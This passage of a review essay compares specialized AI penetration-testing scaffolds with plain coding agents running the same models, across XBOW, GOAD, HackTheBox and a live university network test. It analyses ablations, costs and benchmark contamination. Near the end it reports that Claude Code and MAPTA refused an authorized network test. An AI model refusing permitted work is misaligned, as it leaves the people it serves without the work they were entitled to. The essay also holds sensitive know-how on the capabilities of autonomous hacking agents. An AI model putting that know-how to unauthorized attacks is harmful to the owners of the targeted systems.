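The experiment doesn't isolate the difficulty index either, because the researchers added it together with the tree search. They came closest to isolating it in a separate test on retired HackTheBox machines, where they varied how strongly the index affected the choice of branch. The agent completed 68.4% of the sub-tasks when the index had no effect and 73.8% at the chosen setting, which suggests a real but modest benefit. However, the test used GPT-4o, and the researchers used the same data to choose the setting. Giving all four parts of the index equal weight lowered the score by less than three points, so the exact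 weights mattered little.

PentestGPT v2 also entered a live HackTheBox season in 2025, whose machines were new and had no published solutions. It completed 10 of the 13 machines and finished in the top 100 of 8,036 participants, so its results don't depend entirely on memorized answers. No plain agent entered alongside it, so the scaffold's share of that success is unknown.

The newer version of Cochise has since done better on GOAD with newer models, without a difficulty index or search formula. The separate record of the attack that its planner keeps may still be useful, but the elaborate search no longer looks necessary for a network of this size.

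### When failure is a poor guide

PentestGPT v2 failed on only one of the 13 practice machines, PlayerTwo, which runs a custom communication protocol with no public documentation. The agent correctly identified the service and started testing it, but the system dropped this correct branch after three failed attempts. Repeated failure affects the index the same way whether a path is hopeless or merely unfamiliar.

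The published formula also makes the decision to drop a branch depend heavily on how full the context window is. With the longest horizon, the weakest evidence, three failures in a row and the usual smoothing, H, E and S contribute a total of 0.67, so the index can pass the 0.8 threshold only if the window is about two-thirds full. Two agents with identical evidence about a branch could therefore treat it differently because one had read more tool output.

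Another problem is that some companies install decoy services that look vulnerable in order to catch intruders. A convincing decoy would raise E and lower the index, drawing the agent toward it.

NeuroSploit, the Active Directory system built by dos Santos, uses evidence scores to assess claims rather than to make choices. It assigns each finding a probability and doesn't report the finding while the evidence is ambiguous. For example, if the agent seems to have cracked a password, the software requires a successful login with it before the attack can continue. Models used without NeuroSploit produced 3.2 times as many false positives. But NeuroSploit also has a second model review each finding and gives the first one detailed instructions, so the probabilities may explain only part of the difference.

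### Adding one function at a time

Huang, Dave and colleagues (2025), in *From Capabilities to Performance*, avoided the problem of a fixed order by testing five additions separately: a shared memory of earlier results, structured messages between agents, a check that skips unnecessary commands, replanning after a failure, and real-time monitoring of network events. They used the frameworks PentestGPT, AutoAttacker and PenHeal, all running GPT-4. The agents attempted sub-tasks on practice machines, and people intervened when the agents needed help.

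| Percentage points gained | AutoAttacker | PentestGPT | PenHeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score before any addition | 25.9% | 41.2% | 52.1% |
| Shared memory | +12.3 | +13.7 | +4.2 |
| Messages between agents | +15.6 | +16.2 | +11.8 |
| Skipping unnecessary commands | +14.1 | +12.9 | +6.6 |
| Replanning | +27.1 | +11.0 | +20.3 |
| Real-time monitoring | +5.0 | +5.0 | +5.0 |

Memory helped all three frameworks, but replanning helped AutoAttacker and PenHeal most, and messages helped PentestGPT most. The researchers' analysis of agents caught in loops also suggests that other problems mattered more than memory. They attribute 68% of those cases to instructions with no clear stopping condition and only 22% to agents that didn't share what they knew.

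Huang and colleagues also list a maximum score of 100% for every framework. Each framework's starting score and five gains add up to exactly 100%, so the maximum appears to be a sum, not the result of running all five additions together. The real combined gain would probably be smaller, because shared memory and messages partly do the same job.

The study can't settle whether the frameworks made GPT-4 worse, because its scores don't seem to be comparable. GPT-4 without any framework scored 72.7%, slightly higher than the best result from a single addition, 72.4% for PenHeal with replanning. If the scores were comparable, this would suggest that the additions mostly repaired problems the frameworks had created. However, GPT-4's figure is the simple average of its results on seven types of task. The same calculation gives PenHeal 73%, PentestGPT 69% and AutoAttacker 46%, all far above their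 starting scores in the table.

Of the five parts, real-time monitoring most clearly complements a reasoning model. Without it, every system failed all the tasks that involved intercepting traffic between two machines. A model that acts only between commands can't respond to something that lasts a fraction of a second, however well it reasons. But a capable agent with a shell might write its own monitoring program.

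### Summaries in general coding agents

Most current coding agents manage long sessions through compaction, replacing the record with an automatic summary, as in the AISI tests. According to *Slipstream* (2026), agents usually do this well before the context window is full, because a long context can make them less accurate. Deng and colleagues gave the same reason for their 40% limit.

*Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code, found that agents compact their context in different ways. Codex can do it either before a user's turn or in the middle of a task. Google's Gemini CLI was the only agent studied that checked its own summaries.

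Compaction saves space, but the model has to choose what to keep before it knows which details will matter. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) states formally that a summary can't be tailored to a question that comes up later, and that once a summary has lost the answer, further summaries can't restore it. Each new summary can also distort details a little more, according to *CliffCompaction* (2026). *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) describes a coding agent that lost an earlier decision through compaction and then behaved differently.

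PentestGPT v2 puts off that choice by keeping every recorded fact in a database and selecting the relevant ones when the agent reaches a particular target. But the database can't return a fact that the system never recorded.

A plain agent can get much of the same benefit by saving notes to a file, but only if it reads them again. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the logs of 13 hacking frameworks and two plain coding agents on 22 XBOW tasks. One framework, Tinyctfer, gave the model tools for writing and reading notes. The model wrote notes often but read them in only two runs, once to sum up at the end and once in a run where the notes led it to keep repeating an attack that didn't work.

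Another framework, SickHackShark, solved this problem by putting the notes back into the model's context in every round. Peng and colleagues credit this feature for the framework's success on a task that required combining several vulnerabilities. But both plain agents, built on Claude Code and Kimi CLI, also completed that task in at least one of their two attempts, so it didn't require automatic notes, though they may make success more likely.

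The researchers conclude that the memory management in general coding agents avoids many faults of homemade systems. One hacking framework summarized its record whenever it passed 6,400 tokens, losing clues before the agent could use them. Another kept only the last ten messages and repeated work. The researchers also think general agents are at a disadvantage in long attacks, because nothing in their design specifically preserves passwords and other key findings. Their experiment is a limited test of that view, since the two frameworks built on these coding agents usually compacted their context only on the four hard tasks. The experiment also used the non-reasoning version of DeepSeek V3.2, so the results may not apply to reasoning models.

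### Forgetting or failing to commit

Extra memory helps only if forgetting is limiting the agent. Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues tested this in *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026), using a newer autonomous system from PentestGPT's developers, running Claude Opus 4.8. A supervisor chooses each task and an executor carries it out. The system stores everything in a database but shows the supervisor only a small selection, including the six most recent observations, so the supervisor may no longer see older findings. The researchers added notes on everything the agent had already examined, which the supervisor could consult before ordering more exploration.

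The system solved all three practice machines in every valid run, with or without the notes. On one machine, Tr0ll, the supervisor needed an average of 6.3 decisions with notes and 9.0 without, but each average comes from only three runs. The notes were meant to prevent repeated tasks, but the agent never repeated one, even without them. Lovelace and colleagues point out that the machines were too short to test long-term memory.

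The researchers also added memory to the original PentestGPT, which they ran with the open-weight model Kimi K2.5. An extra model call updated the notes in every round. On the one machine they tested, the notes nearly tripled the reasoning time per round and brought no benefit. In the newer system, ordinary code copied the findings without extra model calls. How the scaffold saves its notes can therefore affect the amount of computation more than whether it has them.

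Kimi's failures without the added notes seemed to come mostly from poor judgment. In all three stalled runs that the researchers reviewed, the model kept varying an approach that wasn't working, even though its record already contained clues to a better one. In one run, it also forgot earlier analysis for much of the run, but it failed because it misread a later clue.

For a longer test, Lovelace and colleagues ran the newer system with Claude Opus 5 on Enigma, a more complicated HackTheBox machine, without the added notes. All three runs reached their decision limit without getting in. Each created between 56 and 59 tasks, almost all for exploring or testing, and two of the final records contain no attempt at an attack. The supervisor never assigned the same task twice, so it hadn't lost track of its earlier work, but it kept splitting its work on the same two services into smaller and smaller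 questions.

This supports Deng and colleagues on one point, that even a strong recent model can explore indefinitely without committing to an attack. The scaffold may have contributed, because the supervisor could see only part of the record and order only one task at a time. A plain agent running Opus 5 might have behaved differently, but the researchers didn't test one.

PentestGPT v2's difficulty index might not have helped on Enigma either. When a path looks hard and the evidence is weak, the index makes the agent gather more information, which this agent was already doing too much. Lovelace and colleagues instead suggest requiring the agent to choose a specific theory of the attack, try it within a limited budget, and switch to another when the budget runs out.

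## Specialized systems against plain agents running the same model

If a scaffold's score falls when researchers remove one part, the scaffold depends on that part. A good general agent might still do as well with none of the parts. Most of the same-model comparisons that could show this use the XBOW benchmark, because many developers have published scores on it.

### Older frameworks on newer models

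Deng and colleagues tested whether old scaffolds lose their value by running five of them on newer models: PentestGPT, PentestAgent, VulnBot, Cochise and AutoPT. AutoPT is a single agent that moves through a fixed set of stages. Each score is the best of three trials.

| XBOW tasks solved | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT | 27% | 42% | 15 |
| AutoPT | 28% | 40% | 12 |
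| PentestAgent | 34% | 49% | 15 |
| Cochise | 34% | 43% | 9 |
| VulnBot | 39% | 45% | 6 |

The best framework solved 44% more tasks than the worst with GPT-4o, but only 22.5% more with GPT-5. Deng and colleagues conclude that the benefits of these designs fade quickly as models improve.

The relative spread shrank partly because all the scores rose. The gap in percentage points fell only from 12 to 9, and if it had stayed at 12, the relative spread would still have dropped to 30%. The frameworks converged even less when measured by failures. With GPT-4o, the worst framework left 20% more tasks unsolved than the best, and with GPT-5 the difference was 18%.

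The gap also seems to have stopped narrowing. In a later test, the same frameworks, excluding Cochise, ran on GPT-5.2 with thinking mode on and scored between 50% and 61%, an 11-point gap about as wide as the original one. On the 13 practice machines, the paper reports that the spread shrank from two machines to one, but this excludes Cochise, which stayed at four while the others reached seven or eight.

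The gap between scaffolds has narrowed more clearly in software engineering. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, collects scores for different scaffolds on a programming benchmark. Scores ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only from 73.2% to 77.6% with Claude Opus 4 or 4.5, where a minimal agent came within a percentage point of the best. However, the second range covers only three scaffolds and mixes two models.

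A bigger limitation of the comparison of hacking frameworks is that it includes no plain agent. Deng and colleagues tested one in their own ablation, where GPT-5.2 with thinking on and only a shell solved 54% of the tasks. The four older frameworks, running the same model in the same mode, averaged 55%. PentestGPT and AutoPT did slightly worse than the plain agent, VulnBot did slightly better, and only PentestAgent was clearly ahead, at 61%.

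### Thinking mode in simple and elaborate systems

If a model's internal reasoning can replace a scaffold, turning on thinking mode should help the least structured systems most, because the most structured ones would already have a substitute for it. Deng and colleagues ran each system on three models with thinking mode on and off, which allows a rough test of this prediction.

| Points gained on XBOW from thinking | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Average |
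|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPT | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7.0 |
| PentestGPT | 8 | 7 | 7 | 7.3 |
| PentestAgent | 9 | 6 | 8 | 7.7 |
| VulnBot | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8.0 |
| PentestGPT v2 | 9 | 10 | 3 | 7.3 |

The averages are within one point of each other, and scores varied by two or three points between trials. PentestGPT v2, the most elaborate system, gained the most from thinking with Opus 4.5 and the least with Gemini 3 Pro. The paper's range of 6 to 10 points for all systems leaves out the gain of three. The Gemini result fits the prediction, but the Opus result contradicts it, even though PentestGPT v2 started at 81% and had the least room to improve.

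The table therefore gives little support to the idea that reasoning replaces scaffolding, but it is a weak test because every system in it has some external structure. The prediction is about a plain agent, and Deng and colleagues don't report how their shell-only version performed without thinking.

Whether reasoning helps inside a scaffold also depends on how the model reasons. XBOW, the company that published the benchmark, sells a specialized hacking system. In *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance*, de Moor and Ziegler (2025) report that early reasoning models made the system perform worse. One agent running DeepSeek R1 spent many minutes deducing where a flaw must be before sending a single request to the website, and its attack script then got every address wrong. Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning mode helped very slightly. With GPT-5, which gathered information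 while it planned, the score on internal tests rose to 79%, from 55% with a mixture of Claude Sonnet and Gemini models.

De Moor and Ziegler present this as evidence for their platform, since OpenAI had found GPT-5 no better at hacking than o3. But OpenAI used different tests. XBOW changed the model and kept the scaffold, so the extra 24 points show the effect of changing the model. To measure the platform's effect, XBOW would have had to run GPT-5 in a plain agent on the same targets.

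*XBOW Analysis*, by the makers of the open-source hacking agent pwnkit, reports that a higher reasoning setting made the agent slower and did not help it find more flags. *BypassGym* (2026), which tests a different hacking skill, found that more reasoning did not always help and that the better scaffold depended on the model.

### Plain coding agents on all 104 tasks

*Baselines Before Architecture*, a July 2026 paper by Ananda Dhakal, Krish Neupane and Aarjan Chaudhary of Kroda Labs, provided the baseline that earlier papers lacked. It tested three general coding agents, Codex, OpenCode and Pi, on the full benchmark without adapting them to security work.

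Each attempt followed the same procedure:

1. Software started one vulnerable application and planted a new random flag in it, so a flag remembered from training would be useless.
2. The agent started in an isolated folder with the application's web address. It could not see the host computer or the software running the target.
3. The agent worked until it finished or reached a spending limit.
4. The task counted as solved if the new flag appeared in the session record.

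The researchers added no planner, team of agents, searchable documentation, attack tree or browser checks. But the agents ran on Kali Linux, which comes with security programs, so "plain" here means a general agent loop with access to ordinary hacking tools.

The first comparison used GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort, with a limit of $0.75 per task.

| GPT-5, 104 tasks | First pass | Second pass | Solved at least once | Solved both times | Cost per pass |
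|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 70 | 70 | 81 | 59 | $27.71 |
| OpenCode | 57 | 54 | 67 | 44 | $11.93 |
| Pi | 58 | 46 | 65 | 39 | $12.00 |

Codex did best, and its lead in the first pass was too large to be likely by chance (p = 0.015 against OpenCode and 0.023 against Pi). It also cost more than twice as much, because the other two gave up sooner on many tasks. But the extra spending doesn't fully explain its lead, since two passes of OpenCode cost $23.86 and together solved 67 tasks, while one pass of Codex cost slightly more and solved 70. Codex may also have benefited from running a model made by its own developer.

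Dhakal and colleagues then gave Codex instructions for security testing. It solved 64 and 58 tasks in two passes with a detailed task prompt, and 60 and 68 with a prompt covering the whole system. Both averages were below the 70 it solved with its default instructions, and each pass cost about $5 more with either prompt. Two passes per prompt are too few to show how much the instructions hurt performance, but there is no sign that they helped.

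Other developers have had similar results. When pwnkit's developers gave their agent a 770-line guide to vulnerabilities, it detected one more flaw but captured no more flags. They concluded that the model already knew the techniques. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of coding agents, cites an experiment in which better tools, middleware (code between the model and its tools) and long-term memory each raised a programming score. A new system prompt alone lowered the score by 2.3 points.

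These findings don't contradict those of Dahiya and colleagues, whose written testing methods helped Claude Code in an audit-style test. XBOW requires only one working attack per application, and a long checklist may distract the agent from finding it.

Filters against false alarms can also do harm. pwnkit's *how to read an ai pentest benchmark leaderboard* (2026) describes a small test on 14 hard XBOW tasks, all with access to the source code. The agent ran twice in each setup. It solved four and then three tasks with no optional features, one and then two with all the default features, and none in either run with only its false-alarm filters, which had discarded real findings. The result is tentative because each run attempted each task only once, and in a later test one of the filters yielded three more flags than the default setup.

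### How far newer models raise the plain agent's score

Dhakal and colleagues next kept Codex and its default instructions, and changed the model.

| Plain Codex | Limit per task | Average solved in one pass | Solved at least once in two passes | Different result in the two passes | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | $0.75 | 67.3% | 77.9% | 22 tasks | $27.71 |
| GPT-5.2 | $1.50 | 79.8% | 88.5% | 18 tasks | $50.49 |
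| GPT-5.5 | $5.00 | 92.3% | 95.2% | 6 tasks | $69.53 |

The spending limit rose with each model, but that can't account for the whole improvement. GPT-5.5 solved 89 tasks for $0.75 or less each, more than GPT-5 solved in both passes combined. GPT-5.5 also used fewer tokens, about 103 million versus 184 million.

The newer models were also more consistent. Among tasks that Codex solved at least once, an average pass solved 86% with GPT-5, 90% with GPT-5.2 and 97% with GPT-5.5. Changing only the model had a similar effect to adding an evaluator and planner in the Turin experiment, where they made GPT-5 more likely to succeed in any single run on the tasks it could solve.

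Even the missing browser mattered less than the Turin results suggested. Codex had no dedicated browser checks, yet it solved cross-site scripting tasks in 72% of its attempts with GPT-5 and 94% with GPT-5.2. AWE, which had its own browser but used an older model, solved 87%. A capable agent with a shell can evidently work around the lack of a browser in most of the benchmark's tasks.

With GPT-5, tasks that Codex solved cost an average of 15 cents each and tasks it failed cost 50 cents, so about 62% of the money went to tasks it didn't solve in that pass. A scaffold that stopped hopeless attempts earlier could save much of that money.

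### Working out the architecture residual

The architecture residual of a specialized system is its score minus plain Codex's score with the same model. With GPT-5, MAPTA solved 80 tasks (76.9%) and plain Codex averaged 70 (67.3%), so the residual is 9.6 points, or ten tasks. For PentestGPT v2 with GPT-5.2, Dhakal and colleagues used the published score of 85%, which is 5.2 points above plain Codex's 79.8%.

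The figures of 9.6 and 5.2 describe different scaffolds, so the drop between them doesn't show that scaffolds lose value as models improve. Showing a trend would require running the same specialized system and the same plain agent on both models. The size of the drop also depends on how the gain is measured. MAPTA left 29% fewer tasks unsolved than Codex, and PentestGPT v2 left 26% fewer, which is nearly the same reduction.

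The 5.2-point residual may also be too high. The caption of Deng and colleagues' results table describes the scores as means of three trials, but their text gives 85% as the best trial and 83% as the mean. The Codex figure is an average, so the fairer residual is 83 − 79.8 = 3.2 points, or about three tasks. On Dhakal and colleagues' proposed scale, a residual between 5 and 15 points means the architecture may help, and one of 5 or less means it adds little. Using the average instead of the best trial moves PentestGPT v2 from the first category to the second.

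The choice of plain agent has a much larger effect.

| Specialized system | Compared with | Residual in points |
|---|---|---|
| MAPTA, GPT-5 | Codex, average pass | +9.6 |
| MAPTA, GPT-5 | OpenCode, average pass | about +24 |
| MAPTA, GPT-5 | Pi, average pass | about +27 |
| MAPTA, GPT-5 | Codex, two passes combined | −1.0 |
| PentestGPT v2, GPT-5.2 | Its developers' shell-only agent | +31 |
| PentestGPT v2, GPT-5.2 | Codex, average pass | +5.2, or +3.2 using its mean |
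| PentestGPT v2, GPT-5.2 | Codex, two passes combined | −3.5 |
| PentestAgent, GPT-5.2 | Codex, average pass | −18.8 |

PentestGPT v2's measured advantage depends largely on the baseline. Its scaffold seems to add 31 points over the shell-only agent in its developers' own ablation, and it adds three to five over Codex. Codex itself beat the shell-only agent by about 26 points, so a well-built general agent achieved most of the gain that the ablation attributed to tools, search and memory. Codex probably did better partly because the shell-only agent dropped old material as its context filled. Codex may also have spent more on each task.

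The older frameworks do far worse in this comparison. PentestAgent, the best of them, solved 61% with GPT-5.2 and 49% with GPT-5, about 18 points below plain Codex in both cases. The scoring also favored PentestAgent, because its scores were the best of three trials while Codex's were averages. Only very large differences in setup could reverse that result.

General coding agents also differ from one another with other models. Endor Labs' *Claude Fable 5 take two* reports that, with the same model, Cursor produced working code in 72.6% of cases and secure code in 29%, while Claude Code produced them in 59.8% and 19%. Menders, at Stanford, describes a 2025 benchmark in which Claude Code exploited 57.5% of the vulnerabilities and Codex 32.5%, while purpose-built agents ranged from 40% to 67.5%. A scaffold from that period could have looked useful or useless depending on which of the two coding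 agents it was compared with.

MAPTA's remaining lead of ten tasks is harder to dismiss, because it is about twice the difference we would expect from chance. Codex got different results on 22 tasks in its two GPT-5 passes. If each of those tasks was equally likely to go either way, the scores of two passes with the same setup would typically differ by about √22, or 4.7 tasks. The same calculation for GPT-5.2 gives 4.2 tasks, so PentestGPT v2's lead of three to five tasks could easily be luck.

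Still, teamwork can't explain MAPTA's ten tasks, because its coordinator worked alone on XBOW. The remaining differences are its prompt, tools, stopping rules and copy of the benchmark. A specialized prompt isn't an obvious explanation, since both security prompts lowered Codex's score. Dhakal and colleagues didn't run MAPTA themselves, so they couldn't separate the effects of these differences.

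MAPTA was also cheaper. It solved 80 tasks for $21.38, while Codex needed two passes and $55.42 to solve 81. Someone who cares only about coverage could replace the scaffold with a second attempt, but at 2.6 times the cost. The saving is less certain for PentestGPT v2. Its developers report a median cost of $0.18 per task, but the $0.49 for Codex with GPT-5.2 is an average, which a few expensive failures raise much more than a median.

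### Repairs, contamination and the ceiling

Scores from different groups are hard to compare because parts of the benchmark no longer work. In April 2026, pwnkit's developers found that 39 of the 104 applications would not start on a clean machine, 36 of them because files from an old version of Linux had moved to another address. Researchers now have to repair the benchmark before using it. Dhakal and colleagues fixed about 40 targets, so their copy differs from the ones that MAPTA and PentestGPT v2 attacked.

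An agent's score can vary widely depending on which tasks are counted and whether runs are combined. The pwnkit developers reported that their agent captured 45 flags on the unrepaired benchmark, which is 43.3% of all 104 tasks or 69.2% of the 65 that started. On a repaired copy, it captured 91 flags, or 87.5%, but only by combining 74 runs with various settings. Assail's *Predator* (2026), a company report on another system, gives 81.7% for one pass over all the tasks, 97.7% for the tasks that ran, and 92.3% when flags captured in any run are counted.

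Several of the highest published scores have similar complications:

- BoxPwnr's 97.1% combines about ten pairings of model and agent loop. Its best single model, in a simple loop, scored 81.7%, according to pwnkit's *Competitive Landscape* (2026).
- Shannon scored 96.15% with access to the applications' source code, on a version of the benchmark with hints removed, as Shannon's *Benchmark results* explains. MAPTA and Codex had no source code.
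- Mako reached 100% after its developers had built or improved about 50 of its tools during the same benchmark campaign.

Mako also shows what a scaffold can do when its developers know the test. It mostly ran Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small and fairly old model, and switched to a stronger one when it got stuck. After a failure, it wrote a new tool, tested it on a live target and added it to its library. Narisetty and Kore (2026) argue from this in *Mako* that tools, rather than reasoning, are scarce. They use the pass@k formula, with p as the chance of picking the right tool on one turn and k as the number of turns. A good description of the tool pushes p toward 1, which makes the task easy.

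The argument is sound for tasks where the right tool already exists. But Mako solved the benchmark's hardest tasks in a median of two turns and the easiest in 7.5, which suggests that some tools were closely fitted to particular tasks. Narisetty and Kore would need to test the finished library on new applications to show that it works more widely. They also didn't run Gemini 2.5 Flash in a plain agent, so Mako's residual can't be calculated.

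Another problem is that models may have seen the tasks in training. Waisman (2024), in *XBOW validation benchmarks*, explains that XBOW hired penetration-testing companies to create original tasks, then published them with a marker string and a request that developers not train on them. The tasks have been public since November 2024, and Shannon's developers have posted full logs of their attempts. Models released since then may have learned how some of the applications work and where their flaws are, which would help them even though the flags are random.

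OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports such memories in a programming benchmark, where every leading model the company tested could reproduce original fixes or details of the problem text for some tasks. In hacking tests, memorization would probably shrink the residual, because a model that already knows where to look needs less help searching. Memorization could also exaggerate the improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

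Finally, plain agents have nearly reached the maximum score on XBOW. Codex with GPT-5.5 averages 92.3%, so even a perfect specialized system could have a residual of only 7.7 points, less than MAPTA's with GPT-5. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar and Reuel, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when it no longer distinguishes the top models, and XBOW is close to no longer distinguishing scaffolds. If a future study finds that a scaffold adds only two or three points on XBOW, we could infer little about its value on harder targets.

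### Newer studies and the missing experiment

More recent studies have mostly varied either the model or the scaffold, and have seldom compared a specialized system with a plain agent. XBOW (2026) reports that its system missed 40% of known vulnerabilities with GPT-5, 18% with Claude Opus 4.6 and 10% with GPT-5.5. Its misses fell by three quarters from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, as did plain Codex's misses on the public benchmark. The tests differ, but the similar drops suggest that a specialized system can benefit from a better model about as much as a plain agent does.

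Ridge Security, another vendor, concluded from 96 tests that success depends more on the system around the model than on the model. ReversingLabs' *Why the smartest LLMs are not-so-smart pen testers* describes the study, which ran eight models in a single scaffold. Grok 4.5 covered 77% of what the study measured, and Gemini 3 Flash covered 52%. Because only the model changed, the results show that the model matters but not how much the scaffold matters.

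Lasso Security paired five models with two general scaffolds and kept the network route and safety filters the same (TechTalks, *Why the agent harness matters as much as the model in AI security*, 2026). Underhill (2026), in *AI Agent Harnesses Can Change Red Teaming Results*, reports that the scaffold could influence the results as much as the model. But the targets were AI applications, and neither scaffold was specialized for hacking. *SWE-Test* (2026), a benchmark for finding vulnerabilities, varies the scaffold and the amount of reasoning, but also uses only general agents.

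When Tencent's security laboratory reran its team of agents with a newer model, it also blocked most internet access, according to Tencent's *Xuanwu Atuin AI on CyberGym* (2026). The restriction makes it harder to look up answers, but comparing the two runs no longer isolates the effect of the model.

Nobody has yet reported an experiment that runs the same model in a plain agent and in a specialized system, each with reasoning on and off. For GPT-5.2, published results cover three of these four conditions, assuming Codex ran it with reasoning on, as it ran GPT-5.

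| GPT-5.2 on XBOW | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Codex | unknown | 79.8% |
| PentestGPT v2 | 76% | 85% |

Codex's score with thinking off is unknown, but it would show whether reasoning replaces part of the scaffold. PentestGPT v2 leads Codex by 5.2 points with thinking on, and it scores 76% with thinking off. If Codex scored 70.8% with thinking off, the lead would be the same in both settings. If Codex scored 60%, turning thinking on would shrink the lead from 16 points to about 5, which would suggest that reasoning replaces part of the scaffold. If Codex scored 75%, the lead would grow from 1 point to about 5, which would suggest that the scaffold helps the model use its reasoning better.

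In the table, plain Codex with reasoning did better than PentestGPT v2 without it, but the scores come from different laboratories, so the comparison is only suggestive. A proper experiment would run both agents with and without reasoning on the same repaired targets. It would also give every condition the same budget per task and let the agent choose how to spend it, including on starting over. Otherwise a scaffold could score higher just because it made more attempts, or a plain agent could match the scaffold's coverage by spending more than twice as much.

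Researchers would also need about seven passes of each system to tell a three-point difference from chance, if results vary between passes as much as Codex's did with GPT-5.2. At Codex's average cost, seven passes with thinking on would come to about $350. With GPT-5.5 or anything newer, they would need harder targets than XBOW's, because the plain agent fails too few of XBOW's tasks for a scaffold to improve much on its score.

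## Long attacks on whole networks

If scaffolds still help reasoning models, they should help in long attacks on whole networks. Most XBOW tasks take one to three steps, so a planner or memory can add little. Small mistakes matter more in longer attacks. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time, and can't retry, would complete about 86% of three-step attacks but only 19% of 32-step ones. It also has to keep track of passwords and open sessions across machines, sometimes for many hours.

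GOAD has only five hosts, too few to settle the question. Better evidence comes from an experiment on a live university network and from the larger simulated networks that AISI built and used during 2026.

### ARTEMIS on a university network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of agents and people on the computer science networks of a large research university, which had about 8,000 hosts on 12 subnets (separate sections of a network). The researchers, most of them at Stanford, paid ten professionals $2,000 each and asked them to spend at least ten hours on the test. The agents worked from the same kind of machine as the professionals.

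The researchers also built their own multi-agent scaffold, ARTEMIS, for long tests on real networks. It works like this:

1. Before the attack begins, the system writes a long, nested to-do list.
2. A supervisor picks a task, and a separate module writes instructions for a new sub-agent to carry it out. The sub-agents are modified copies of Codex. Up to eight ran at once in the study, and on average about three did.
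3. The supervisor reads the sub-agents' logs, sends them further requests and keeps notes.
4. A triage module checks that each claimed vulnerability is new and within the agreed scope, then tries to reproduce it. If it can't, it sends the claim back with an explanation.
5. When the supervisor decides it has finished, the software summarizes the work, clears the context and starts a new session.

Each valid finding earned points for severity, from 1 (informational) to 8 (critical), plus points for how hard it was to detect and how hard it was to exploit. If a tester confirmed a flaw without exploiting it, the formula subtracted a fifth of the exploit rating instead of adding the full rating. A critical flaw rated 3 for detection and 3 for exploitation earned 8 + 3 + 3 = 14 points if the tester exploited it and 8 + 3 − 0.6 = 10.4 if the tester only confirmed it.

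| System and model | Submitted | Valid | Severity points | Complexity points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS, mixture of models | 11 | 82% | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 57% | 13 | 10.6 | 23.6 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 12 | 7.4 | 19.4 |

CyAgent is a simple single-agent scaffold from an earlier hacking benchmark. The ten professionals scored between 25.4 and 111.4. ARTEMIS with the mixture of models came second overall, beating nine of them. ARTEMIS with GPT-5 alone beat five, one by only 0.2 points, and Codex beat two.

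ARTEMIS's second-place result is weak evidence about its scaffold, because no other system ran the same mixture of models. The supervisor switched among five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the sub-agents ran Claude Sonnet 4. Lin and colleagues attribute this version's lead over the GPT-5 version to Sonnet 4's better knowledge of security. But Sonnet 4 beat GPT-5 by only 4 points in CyAgent, while the two versions of ARTEMIS were 42 points apart. Switching the supervisor's model may also have helped, since different models are less likely to overlook the same things. Each version ran only once, so luck could also explain part of the gap.

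Three systems ran GPT-5 and completed the test, so they can be compared without a difference in model. ARTEMIS scored 14.6 points more than Codex, roughly the value of one critical finding. ARTEMIS had six valid findings and Codex had four, but each found two critical flaws, and Codex found more high-severity flaws. Most of ARTEMIS's lead came from complexity points.

Running time probably explains some of that lead. Codex stopped on its own in under 20 minutes, while ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, of which the researchers scored the first ten. Codex reached 73% of ARTEMIS's score in about 3% of the scored time. ARTEMIS's sub-agents are copies of Codex, so the experiment partly compares one run of Codex with many. A fairer baseline would restart Codex whenever it stopped, give it a list of what it had already found, and continue for ten hours. That would copy the last step of ARTEMIS's loop without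 its supervisor, to-do list or triage module.

Extra time doesn't guarantee a higher score, though. CyAgent ran for almost two hours with the same model as Codex and scored half as much. A restarted Codex might also have kept reporting the same easy flaws. ARTEMIS's to-do list and notes were meant to prevent that repetition.

Three other systems found nothing. Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task, and Incalmo got stuck in early reconnaissance, which Lin and colleagues blame on its rigid task graph. ARTEMIS ran the same underlying models without a refusal, so whether a model refuses depends partly on the software and instructions around it. The refusals don't show how well Claude Code or MAPTA would have attacked the network, so they aren't evidence that ARTEMIS's architecture is better at attacking. Codex and CyAgent didn't refuse, so refusals can't explain ARTEMIS's lead over them.

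ARTEMIS's triage module didn't clearly reduce false positives. With GPT-5, 55% of ARTEMIS's submissions were valid, compared with 57% for Codex and 80% for CyAgent, neither of which had such a module. One of ARTEMIS's invalid submissions was a duplicate. Eight of the ten professionals submitted nothing invalid. In one case, ARTEMIS reported a successful login because the server returned a success code, but the site had sent it back to the login page, which a person using a browser would have noticed immediately. Triage may still have prevented some false positives, but the researchers didn't test ARTEMIS without it.

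The lack of a graphical interface also made ARTEMIS miss an important finding. Eight of the ten professionals discovered that they could take control of a Windows machine through a web page. ARTEMIS examined the same page, reported some minor misconfigurations and moved on. But working from a command line helped it exploit an old server that human testers tried and gave up on. Modern browsers refuse to load that server's pages because its encryption is outdated.

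ARTEMIS found each of four flaws it had missed at least once after the researchers gave it hints. The researchers conclude that it had more trouble recognizing vulnerabilities than exploiting them. Bouchari and colleagues found the same with GPT-5 on XBOW. Adding a supervisor or running the model longer doesn't directly supply the knowledge needed to recognize a vulnerability, although a longer run gives the model more chances to apply what it knows.

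The study's summary compares ARTEMIS's cost of $18 an hour with $60 for a professional. The $18 version ran GPT-5 and beat half the professionals. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, about the same as a professional, or $944 for its full 16 hours.

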